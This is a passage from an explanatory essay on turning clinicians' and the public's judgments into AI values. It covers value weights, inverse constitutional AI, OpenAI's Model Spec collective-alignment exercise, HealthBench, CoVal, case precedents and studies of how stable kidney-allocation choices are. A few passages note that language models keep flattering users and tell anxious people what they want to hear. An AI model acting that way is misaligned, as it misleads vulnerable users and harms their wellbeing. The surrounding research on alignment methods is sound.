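This reply is convincing for the comparison between models but less so for any single profile. A hospital that wanted to know which principle its staff put first would be relying on a single profile, the less stable part of the results. The re-marking was also a weak test. The 50 cases have eight marks each, or 400 in total, and the new ratings changed only 38. For another 142, the physicians reached no majority and the team kept the original mark, so the most disputed marks stayed the same. A harder test would be to pick one of the new ratings at random for each case, estimate the profiles again, and repeat this many times.

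### What 50 choices cannot separate

Even with perfect marks, 50 choices between two options contain limited information. Suppose a value differs by one point in every case and the doctor is close to undecided each time. The standard error of its weight is then roughly

1 ÷ √(50 × 0.25) = 0.28

even if the other three weights are already known. For the doctor in the example, whose share for autonomy is 61% at the team's temperature, one standard error in either direction would give a share of 35% or 82%. Some values also come up less often than others. Autonomy conflicts with non-maleficence in 28 of the cases, but justice does so in only 12.

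A larger number of cases would reduce this error, but it wouldn't separate a doctor's values from her beliefs about the facts. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to diagnose a disease, and she considers a missed disease c times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, she should make the diagnosis when

p × c > 1 − p

A doctor who treats a patient when she puts the probability of disease at 20% must consider a missed disease more than four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If she privately puts the probability at 50%, she need only consider a missed disease worse to make the same decision. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask for the probability separately and use it to estimate the relative weights of the two errors.

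VALUEPRISM has no such step, and unlike the Barcelona questionnaire, it doesn't show everyone the same predicted outcome. If two doctors disagreed only about how disabled the premature baby would be, the program could record their disagreement as a difference in values.

Like the Barcelona verdicts, the marks do not record the size of an effect, but comparisons between measured quantities can include it. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models compare pairs of synthetic glucose records from people with type 1 diabetes. These records show how large each difference is.

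Without sizes, the choices also can't distinguish a doctor who would never override a competent refusal from one who cares a great deal about autonomy. No difference in the table is larger than 2, so a weight for autonomy more than twice the other three combined would decide every case where the treatments differ on autonomy. Both doctors would make the same 50 choices, but they might choose differently for a patient whose refusal would put thousands of other people at risk.

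The model also gives each principle a single weight across psychiatry, transplants and newborn care. A doctor might defer to an adult who refuses treatment for himself but be much less willing to defer to parents who refuse it for their child. Her estimated weight for autonomy would fall between the two attitudes and describe neither. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how priorities vary with the clinical situation, and that a forced choice leaves out much of what doctors do with a dilemma, such as gathering information, consulting colleagues and negotiating with the family.

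### Getting the weights into a system

VALUEPRISM only measures priorities. A programmer could try to build them into software that scores treatments by using the pooled weights. Someone would then have to mark every real decision the same way as the benchmark cases, and even the physicians who worked on those cases often disagreed about the marks. The weights also would not work with scores on another scale, such as the decimal scores from the Barcelona team's treatment recommender.

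Experiments suggest that simply telling a language model which priorities to adopt works only partly. Yamin and colleagues told four models exactly how much weight to give a missed disease, a false alarm and a postponed decision, then estimated the weights implied by their new decisions. These usually moved in the right direction but often fell short of the target or overshot it. With GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings when the model reasoned at length and in 25% when it reasoned briefly.

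The researchers also found that a prompt can accidentally change a model's priorities. They added the probability of disease to the question, intending to change only the models' beliefs, but the models also became more decisive, as if putting off a decision had become worse.

The researchers also couldn't learn the models' priorities just by asking. The costs that models reported for a type of decision predicted 24% to 58% of their choices, depending on the model. The costs estimated from their behaviour matched 61% to 82%, but this comparison favours the estimates because the researchers had fitted them to those same choices.

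A patient's own words may also have a limited effect. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models one cancer case and one heart case, and added statements such as a patient's preference for quality of life over length of life. The models' responses always acknowledged the patient's values, but their recommendations moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but that change is 4 points, so the correct range is about 13% to 27%.

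Some of that stability is reasonable, because a statement such as a wish to be involved in decisions does not call for more or less aggressive treatment. It is more worrying that when a statement did imply a direction, Gemini 3 Pro's advice changed in that direction only 62.5% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1's always did. Basu tried six ways of changing the prompt for GPT-5.2, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. Making the model list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the effect of those values. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, because there were only two cases and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice.

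Developers could also train a model to reproduce the physicians' votes, but Chandak and colleagues warn against using VALUEPRISM as a target in this way. All 50 cases are public, so a model could learn the panel's answers to them without giving a new patient's wishes any more weight.

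## Turning case judgments into written guidance, or using them as precedents

The Barcelona formulas and VALUEPRISM's value weights both depend on variables that somebody has to define in advance, such as a pain score or a mark for whether surgery promotes autonomy. Language models make that step optional because they can follow instructions in ordinary prose and compare a new case with an old one. Instead of writing an equation, developers can condense people's judgments into written principles, turn them into criteria for marking answers, or keep them as cases for the model to consult. However, this leaves the model to interpret the words in each new situation.

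### From preferences to principles

Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, starts with a list of written principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing AI training with the work of judges, explains that a second model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. Developers then use these choices to train the main model.

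Inverse constitutional AI works in the opposite direction. It starts with people's choices between answers and looks for principles that would explain them. Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced a version in 2024 that works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers, together with the person's choice, and suggests principles that could explain the choice.
2. A program groups suggestions that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
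3. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the preferred answer, favours the other one or does not apply.
4. The program keeps the principles with the best record. These form the constitution.
5. A model that sees the constitution but not the choices tries to predict them, and the researchers count how often it succeeds.

Suppose nurses have compared 100 pairs of replies to patients' questions, and the first two steps leave three principles.

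| Prefer the reply that... | Favours the nurses' choice | Favours the other reply | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| explains when to seek urgent care | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| is shorter | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| avoids giving a child's dose without knowing the child's weight | 6 | 0 | 94 |

If the program ranks the principles by correct predictions minus wrong ones, it can easily exclude a rare but serious concern. The three principles score 25, 16 and 6, so a constitution with room for two would include the one about brevity and omit the one about doses, although the dose principle was the only one that never failed.

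The nurses may have rejected the longer replies because those contained irrelevant advice, and may not value brevity itself. The program searches for principles that match people's choices, but those principles can differ from people's reasons for choosing. Testing the constitution on new pairs would expose a principle that had matched by chance, but brevity would still pass if the better replies were usually shorter.

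A nurse who sees brevity on the finished list can at least object and have it removed. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) counts this among the benefits of writing values down, because clinicians, regulators and users cannot challenge values that nobody has stated. Its main argument is that without stated values, training relies on signals such as users' preferences, which only imperfectly match what developers want to teach.

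### The public and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI used people's rankings to revise principles it had already written in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as an evolving document that covers both background values and explicit rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English.

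The participants did not have to read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice, in their native language if they preferred.

OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

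The 80% figure depends on the model that ranked the answers as well as on the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model might have agreed with people on many of the prompts without seeing it. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would be a useful control, but OpenAI does not report one.

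The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. It kept the proposals that brought the ranker's order closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported the intention behind each change.

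The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed, such as when they inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But if OpenAI consulted far more people, no researcher could read everything, while the automated version could. However, the automated version selects wording that works for one ranker, and another model might interpret the same words differently.

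OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec already intended, from changes of principle, which were harder to get accepted the more authority the existing rule had. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, the company adopted a clarification on political content but not the proposals on tailored political content and erotica for adults.

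OpenAI had good reasons to be cautious about both political persuasion and erotica. A participant who approves of one persuasive political message is not considering what would happen if somebody requested a million of them. Participants also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on the model. A single scenario rarely includes such consequences, so somebody has to consider them separately. OpenAI did that here, which gave it the final say over which of the public's views counted.

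The participants never saw the proposed changes. OpenAI admits that its proposals may not match what the participants meant, and that it would have to go back and ask them to find out. A hospital with 20 clinicians could easily add this step by having them read the draft principles and a few answers that each principle would change.

### Criteria for a single conversation

A general principle has to cover thousands of conversations, which makes it vague. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well language models handle health questions, instead uses separate criteria for each conversation. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

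Each criterion has a number of points, which are negative if it describes a mistake. Suppose a patient has missed a blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two. A physician might write these criteria:

- Advises against doubling the dose: +8
- Asks which medicine it is: +4
- Sends the patient to the emergency department without a reason: −5

An answer that advises against doubling but sends the patient to hospital gets 8 − 5 = 3 points out of a possible 12, or 25%. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets. OpenAI found that this model agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a grader, though a grader could meet it even if physicians often disagreed.

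The physician who writes these criteria only has to know what a good answer to this patient would contain, and doesn't need a general theory of beneficence. The points also record how much each part of the answer matters, which the Barcelona questionnaire's three-way verdicts leave out.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same format for questions about values, with criteria from participants in the collective alignment exercise. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could also write and rate their own. After the team removed unusable responses, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

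The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. One prompt comes from a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A shorter version, CoVal-core, has at most four compatible criteria per prompt. Under its criteria for the manager's prompt, the model should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage advertising jobs to men only. The shorter list is easier to apply, but it omits both the explicit moral objection and the neutral tone, so a reader could not tell from it that participants had wanted both.

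To score an answer with the full version, the team adds up the contributions of all the criteria it meets and divides by the highest possible total. Each contribution is

mean rating × ⁴√n

where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more influence, but only slightly. If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10 as well. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so one person's strong opinion can count as much as the moderate opinion of sixteen.

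Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Each person ranked the answer that the original participants had liked best and two rewrites of it, one based on the criteria and one aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Between any two answers, the one a person preferred had the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

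This is well below the 80% for the Model Spec Ranker, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the answers in the first exercise represented different opinions about how the model should respond, while the three in the second were versions of the same popular answer and so were harder to tell apart. The scores predicted the participants' average order better, matching about 75% of its pairs, because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. CoVal-core did as well as the full version, which suggests that four criteria contain most of the useful information for choosing between similar answers.

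Criteria like these help developers evaluate a model on conversations that people have already considered. A new question from a patient has no criteria yet, so somebody has to write them or work out which earlier conversation it resembles.

### Building a collection of cases

Lawyers deal with new situations by looking for precedents. In an AI system, a precedent is a past scenario with an agreed judgment, which the system consults when a similar situation arises. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build a collection of precedents from scratch, using legal advice as their example. (This is a different Feng from the one whose team developed RAINCOAT.)

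They began with 33 seed cases, many of them questions posted on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks for a legal strategy. The games are free, but the company shows advertisements and sells data about its players.

The team then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five types of response an AI system could give, from a warning that the question breaks its content policy to a detailed answer with specific facts. They discussed which would be appropriate and which details, which the team calls key dimensions, would affect their decision. For the game company, these included where it operates, what data it collects and whether any players are children.

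Next, a language model rewrites each seed case along one dimension at a time. For the dimension of data collection by advertisers, it produced three versions of the game company's question:

- The advertisers collect no data.
- They collect data but do not share it with the company.
- They collect data and share it with the company.

Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate each type of response is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also correct details that the language model got wrong.

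This division of labour would suit medicine, because doctors know which facts affect a patient's prognosis, while patients and the public can judge which answers are acceptable. It also resembles the Barcelona team's plan to change one feature of a real patient's case and see whether clinicians change their verdicts.

Changing one dimension at a time keeps the number of cases manageable. If each of the 33 seed cases had five dimensions with three versions each, the model would write 33 × 5 × 3 = 495 cases. Covering every combination would take 33 × 3⁵ = 8,019. But the smaller collection would have few cases in which two details matter together. For example, it might be acceptable to share adult players' data with advertisers, or to collect a limited amount of data from children, but not to share children's data with advertisers.

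Feng and colleagues present a proposal with preliminary examples but report no results from the public ratings. Caputo, who later began working with the team, notes that nobody had used the approach to train a language model when he wrote his essay.

### Deciding by precedent

Two members of the team did test whether precedents lead to better decisions. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide the process into three steps. A hospital could use them to decide whether to recommend surgery for a frail 83-year-old:

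1. **Retrieve.** A program finds the past cases most similar to hers. It converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that does not apply. A verdict on a 73-year-old with the same injury might be a precedent, unless he was much stronger.
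3. **Decide.** The verdicts in the selected precedents determine the answer. If most of those patients had surgery, the system recommends it.

The reviewer does not have to explain why a case is a precedent, which saves much time. Colleagues can still check the decision against the list of selected cases. If two doctors reach different conclusions, they can compare their lists to find the case on which they disagree.

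The experiments tested judgments about online content, not medical decisions. In one task, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the other, 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. The toxicity study's comparison was split evenly between people who had seen toxic content without being its target and people who had also been targeted. Some participants used 15 retrieved cases per decision, while others used written guidelines. The researchers also gave language models the same two kinds of guidance.

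A decision counted as accurate if it matched the group's own earlier decision or rating. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with written guidelines.

| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | +23.3 | +23.9 |
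| Reddit's Games community | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The gains are statistically significant in every row except the last. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less in AmItheAsshole because that community tolerates more ambiguous comments.

After selecting precedents, participants also made a final decision of their own, which could depart from those precedents. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written guidelines. The gains appeared only when the selected precedents determined the result. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with free decisions 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines.

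These effects are large for such a simple method, but one might expect them when accuracy means agreement with past decisions and the process has to follow those decisions. This measure is sensible for a community that wants consistent moderation. But in a hospital that used to undertreat older patients' pain, the same process would reproduce the undertreatment and be rated accurate.

The number of retrieved cases also affected accuracy, which was unpredictable with only one or three. With few cases, even a perfect reviewer who always chose the best precedent available would have made mistakes, because sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right answer. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in the Games community. The differences between neighbouring numbers of cases were not statistically significant, so a hospital would have to find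 a suitable number by trial and error.

Retrieving more cases helps only if the program's measure of similarity is roughly right. Suppose the 83-year-old has a broken hip and is refusing surgery because a previous anaesthetic left her confused for weeks. The program may retrieve cases of other patients with broken hips because their descriptions use the same words. The most useful precedent might be a man with a hernia who refused surgery for the same reason, but his case could be hundredth on the list, where the reviewer would never see it.

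### Agreeing on the case but not the reason

The main argument for precedents is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and Caputo applies the idea to AI. Suppose two doctors agree not to resuscitate a dying man who has asked them not to. One believes his wishes settle the matter, while the other thinks resuscitation would only prolong his suffering. They would have to decide whose reason is correct to write a principle, but they can record their decision as a precedent without resolving that question.

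Sunstein also thinks cases restrain the people who apply them, because a judge who has to explain how a new case resembles several old ones has less freedom to reach the conclusion he already wanted. In the notorious 1927 case *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize a woman against her will. The judge who wrote the decision did draw analogies to earlier cases, but Sunstein argues that he was really reasoning from a very broad principle, the public welfare, without testing it against narrower principles that fitted the same cases.

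The evidence is mixed on whether people agree more readily on cases than on principles. Caputo describes an exercise in which Anthropic let about 1,000 people propose and vote on principles for a constitution. Two groups of participants disagreed strongly about some of them, such as whether AI should put the common good before individual preferences. But medical ethics seems to show the opposite pattern. Doctors widely accept the four principles of medical ethics, while the 25 physicians in the VALUEPRISM study often disagreed about what to do. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the VALUEPRISM team chose cases that would divide people, and the four principles are easy to accept partly because they aren't ranked. A better test would be to ask the same people about ordinary cases and about the specific rules that would settle them.

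Any two patients are alike and different in countless ways, so applying a precedent also requires a standard for which similarities matter, and the precedent itself can't supply one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to do the same. The boy can't tell from watching whether he has to use the same hand, or whether the rule also applies in a theatre. Sunstein accepts that people need some theory of which similarities matter, but thinks they can build much of it from narrow principles that emerge as they compare cases.

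In a case repository, the experts' key dimensions serve as that theory. Caputo objects that this gives the experts too much power. If they never mention a detail, the language model won't vary it, and the public won't get to say that it matters. He would rather let members of the public choose principles and have a model generate cases to test those principles. People who had chosen different principles would then judge the same cases. Where they agreed, their verdict would become a precedent that did not depend on any one principle.

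This is a good way to find incompletely theorized agreements, but excluding experts from choosing the dimensions makes less sense in medicine than in general ethics. Few patients would know that a blood thinner makes an operation more dangerous. Doctors could easily overlook that a treatment requires a two-hour journey every day, so a hospital would do better to collect dimensions from both groups.

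Precedents can also conflict. In the legal system, a higher court's decision overrides a lower one's, and a legislature can overrule both. Chen and Zhang instead treat every past judgment as equally reliable and decide by majority vote among the selected cases. If five precedents favour surgery and four oppose it, the result is surgery, even if the four are more recent or came from a more careful panel. Caputo recommends explicit higher-order principles for such conflicts, such as the rule that a majority's wishes count for less when basic rights are at stake. A hospital could adopt a rule that no number of precedents overrides a competent patient's refusal. This would combine precedents with a written rule, much as courts do, and both Caputo and Chen and Zhang favour such a combination.

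### Clinical norms that general principles omit

The vaguer a written principle is, the more it leaves to the model. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic replaced a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was surprisingly good at recognising harmful answers, although more specific principles allowed finer control. The researchers warned that a model's idea of what is good for humanity comes from its training data in some complicated way, so it probably varies with language and culture.

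Williams and colleagues argue that this vagueness is dangerous when people use language models for mental health support. Developers' constitutions may mention the user's wellbeing, but they do not specify that a model should withhold reassurance that would reinforce avoidance, or that it should gently challenge a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it. Without such details, the model defaults to a general idea of helpfulness, which tends to favour whatever the user wants to hear.

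Suppose a man with social anxiety asks a chatbot whether it is all right to skip another party because he feels nervous. A friendly reply would reassure him that he should stay home and look after himself. A therapist might prefer a reply that acknowledges his fear and helps him plan to go for half an hour, since avoiding parties tends to make the next one harder.

Her preference could lose its meaning at several points before it affected a chatbot. A program that looked for the principle behind it might infer "encourage people to socialise", which would be poor advice for somebody with flu. Even if the program found the right principle, the model that applies it to pairs of answers would have to recognise avoidance in other situations, such as when a woman asks for help writing an email to cancel a job interview. Developers then usually train a reward model to imitate those judgments on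 a large scale, and train the chatbot to score well with it. Williams and colleagues point out that each stage is a proxy for the one before. The model that judges the answers may also have learned to favour agreeable ones. Keeping the therapist's verdict as a precedent would avoid the search for a principle, but the system would still have to retrieve the case about the party when somebody asks for help cancelling an interview.

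Williams and colleagues propose a clinical constitution, which developers would write with the health professions and with people who have experienced mental illness. It would allow a range of therapeutic approaches and reflect the cultures of the people who use the system. Many of its norms could come from existing professional codes. The proposal is reasonable, but Williams and colleagues have not tested whether training a model on such a document would make it behave differently. They also cite evidence that models still flatter users despite commitments against it, so writing a norm down may not be enough.

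Asking the public to rank answers would probably not produce this norm either. Many people would choose the reply that comforts the anxious man, because it looks kinder. The harm comes from months of similar replies, none of which looks dangerous on its own. People could judge that harm only if the scenario followed him long enough to include the parties he missed.

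## How reliably scenario answers reflect what people value

Formulas, value weights and precedents all start from people's answers to described cases. The physicians in the VALUEPRISM study judged each case once, and the Barcelona team plans to question its clinicians the same way. A single answer is good evidence of a person's values only if they would give it again later and would want the same thing for a real patient. Researchers have tested the first condition most thoroughly by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

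### The same two patients, again and again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people online for a first study and 82 for a second. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of fictional patients, and they could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results come from the 19 participants in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions.

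Here are two of the repeated pairs from the second study, with the participants' choices:

| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
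| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

The researchers calculated each person's response stability for a pair as

stability = times she chose her more frequent choice ÷ times she saw the pair

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who made all ten choices by coin toss would score about 62% on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance.

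Average stability was 99% for the easy pair and 86% for the hard one. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10% to 18% of the time, but the range was about 10% to 14% for the four pairs that actually divided participants. Individuals varied much more than these averages suggest. Some were perfectly stable on a hard pair, while others had a stability of 50%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time for each of the six pairs.

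Suppose a nurse gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

If a physician gives her usual answer to a case 86% of the time, even a perfect model could predict a single new answer only 86% of the time. A program that used one recorded answer to predict her next one would be wrong about a quarter of the time. If she were this inconsistent on all 50 VALUEPRISM cases, about 12 of her answers would change in a second round.

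For a group, 76% is slightly too low because some people answer more consistently than others. If half the people always give the same answer and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time, the average is still 86%, but two answers from the same person match about 80% of the time.

Models can seem to do better than this. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues apparently used the same kidney data and predicted 86% to 92% of answers correctly. But most of those answers were about randomly generated pairs, many of them probably easy. A model can score 90% overall and still do badly on the close cases, where a hospital would most want its help.

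### Close calls

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the hard pair above, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The number of differences between the patients does not explain much either, since the patients in the easy pair also differ on all five features.

The best explanation for unstable answers was that some choices were close for the person making them. Boerstler and colleagues used the same kind of choice model as VALUEPRISM to estimate how much each feature counted for each participant, and scored both patients. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 for the controversial pairs in the second study.

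This is partly reassuring, because people waver most when the patients seem to have about equally strong claims. But close calls are also the most informative about how people weigh values. Almost everyone would give the kidney to a patient who gains 20 years and has two dependants over one who gains 5 and has none, so that choice reveals very little about how many years a dependant is worth. The Barcelona and VALUEPRISM teams looked for cases in which values conflict, so they have probably also selected the cases in which people are most likely to answer differently when asked again.

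### One person, two models

To see whether people's priorities changed as well as their answers, the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session. They used each model to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients, almost six million pairs in the second study. The table shows how often two models made the same prediction.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
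|---|---|---|
| Same person, two sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, two sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The simulated person in the second study serves as a control because it applied the same rule every time. It chose the patient who had waited longer, broke ties by number of dependants, and continued down a fixed list. The models fitted to its answers still disagreed on about 12% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to identify even a simple rule. Instability among the real participants therefore only has to explain the remaining gap of 7 to 9 percentage points.

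Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, someone with fixed priorities who occasionally makes mistakes would produce a similar gap. Real people's rules may also be harder to learn than the simulated rule.

Two models of the same person matched only about 6 points more often than models of two different people, which is a surprisingly small gap. It would probably have been larger if the researchers had trained the models of different people on only one session each. They used all of each person's sessions, which made those models more precise.

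### A change of mind or a lapse

A larger experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The patients they compared now had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair of patients.

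The researchers grouped participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to their sessions. The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features, but the importance of each shifted from session to session.

After 200 comparisons, a participant might rely more on one feature, such as years of life gained, because she is tired and wants to finish sooner or because she has realised that it matters most to her. A designer would want the system to ignore the first kind of change and learn from the second, but both produce the same record of choices. Keswani and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of learning values from choices alone.

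They also trained small neural networks to predict each participant's answers. One type's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But in three of four tests, the error rate for the unstable group also rose as more questions separated the prediction from the training data. Constant random noise would keep the error rate steady, so these people's values or effort were probably changing over time.

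### How people say they decide

Interviews can reveal some of what a record of choices leaves out. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who discussed which features of a kidney patient should matter, then chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices.

The participants differed in how they reasoned as well as in what they cared about. Ten gave a feature more weight in some ranges than in others, for example by using thresholds. Some ignored most features to make the decision manageable, and some gave each patient points for favourable features. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the conversation. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision.

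Researchers often model such decisions with a weighted sum:

priority = w₁ × years gained + w₂ × dependants − w₃ × drinks per day + …

In this formula, every additional drink counts the same. Suppose a participant thinks drinking should count against a patient only above two drinks a day. If the formula has any penalty for drinking, it will rank a non-drinker above a patient who has two drinks a day, which she would consider unfair.

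Counting points causes a different problem. Suppose patient A would gain 15 more years than patient B, but B has waited a year longer and has one more dependant. Someone who gives a point for each advantage would choose B by two points to one, and would still choose B if A's advantage were 25 years instead of 15. No single set of weights can reproduce this rule in general, because the rule ignores the size of each difference.

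A weighted sum may still predict most of these people's choices, since a patient who is better on nearly everything would be chosen under any of the methods. It describes their choices worst near a threshold, or when one patient has one large advantage and the other has several small ones. The interviews can also mislead, because people may describe a tidier method than the one they used. But if a participant says that two drinks a day should not count against anyone, a designer should take that seriously even if the participant's choices suggest otherwise.

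### Permission not to choose

The stability experiments required participants to pick one of the two patients. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this requirement in *Indecision Modeling*. They gave two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney, and let one group also answer "flip a coin".

| Group | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
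|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| 62 people who could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

The more popular patient got 83% in the first group, which had to choose. If people flipped a coin only when they had no preference, splitting the 275 coin flips equally between the patients should give about the same figure, but it gives 77%. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89%. Both differences from 83% are statistically significant. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Many of the people who flipped a coin therefore seem to have leaned toward one patient but not wanted that to determine who got the kidney.

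In the clearest example, people compared two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. They overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A program that learned only from the forced choices would give a great deal of weight to one drink a week.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared several models of indecision, using 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once. For 29 of them, the best-fitting model was that people flip a coin when the patients seem too similar. For another 22, it was that people do so when both patients have strong claims. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers, and several fitted almost equally well, so the results are too weak to explain any one person's indecision. Asking people why they are undecided would be easier.

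Language models rarely abstain. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) let models such as GPT-4o choose a coin flip, and the models did so far less often than people. They still rarely abstained when the researchers changed the option to "I need more information". Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by McElfresh and colleagues' participants. One model's accuracy in predicting new decisions rose from 45% to 66%. None of the four abstained before the training, but all of them did afterwards. In more than 60% of the cases where they abstained, the person had made a choice, and they failed to abstain in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

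A clinical system could treat indecision as a reason to return the case to a doctor or an ethics committee. It cannot learn to recognize indecision from VALUEPRISM's forced choices, because they record reluctant and firm answers the same way.

### Fictional patients and real decisions

Even a stable answer to a hypothetical case may differ from what the person would do or want in reality. The kidney participants had nothing at stake, and half of their answers to the repeated pairs took about six seconds or less. VALUEPRISM's physicians averaged more than a minute per case. Their answers may be more stable because they thought for longer, or less stable because their cases were harder. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or kidney patients might give different results.

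The kidney scenarios also leave out much of what determines a real allocation, including the clinical compatibility, logistics and regulation that Dickerson and colleagues mention. In the United States, a national network designs the allocation policies and maintains a registry for matching, so a lay person's choice between two short profiles has no close counterpart in practice. The answers are better evidence of what people think a policy should consider than of what they would do as surgeons.

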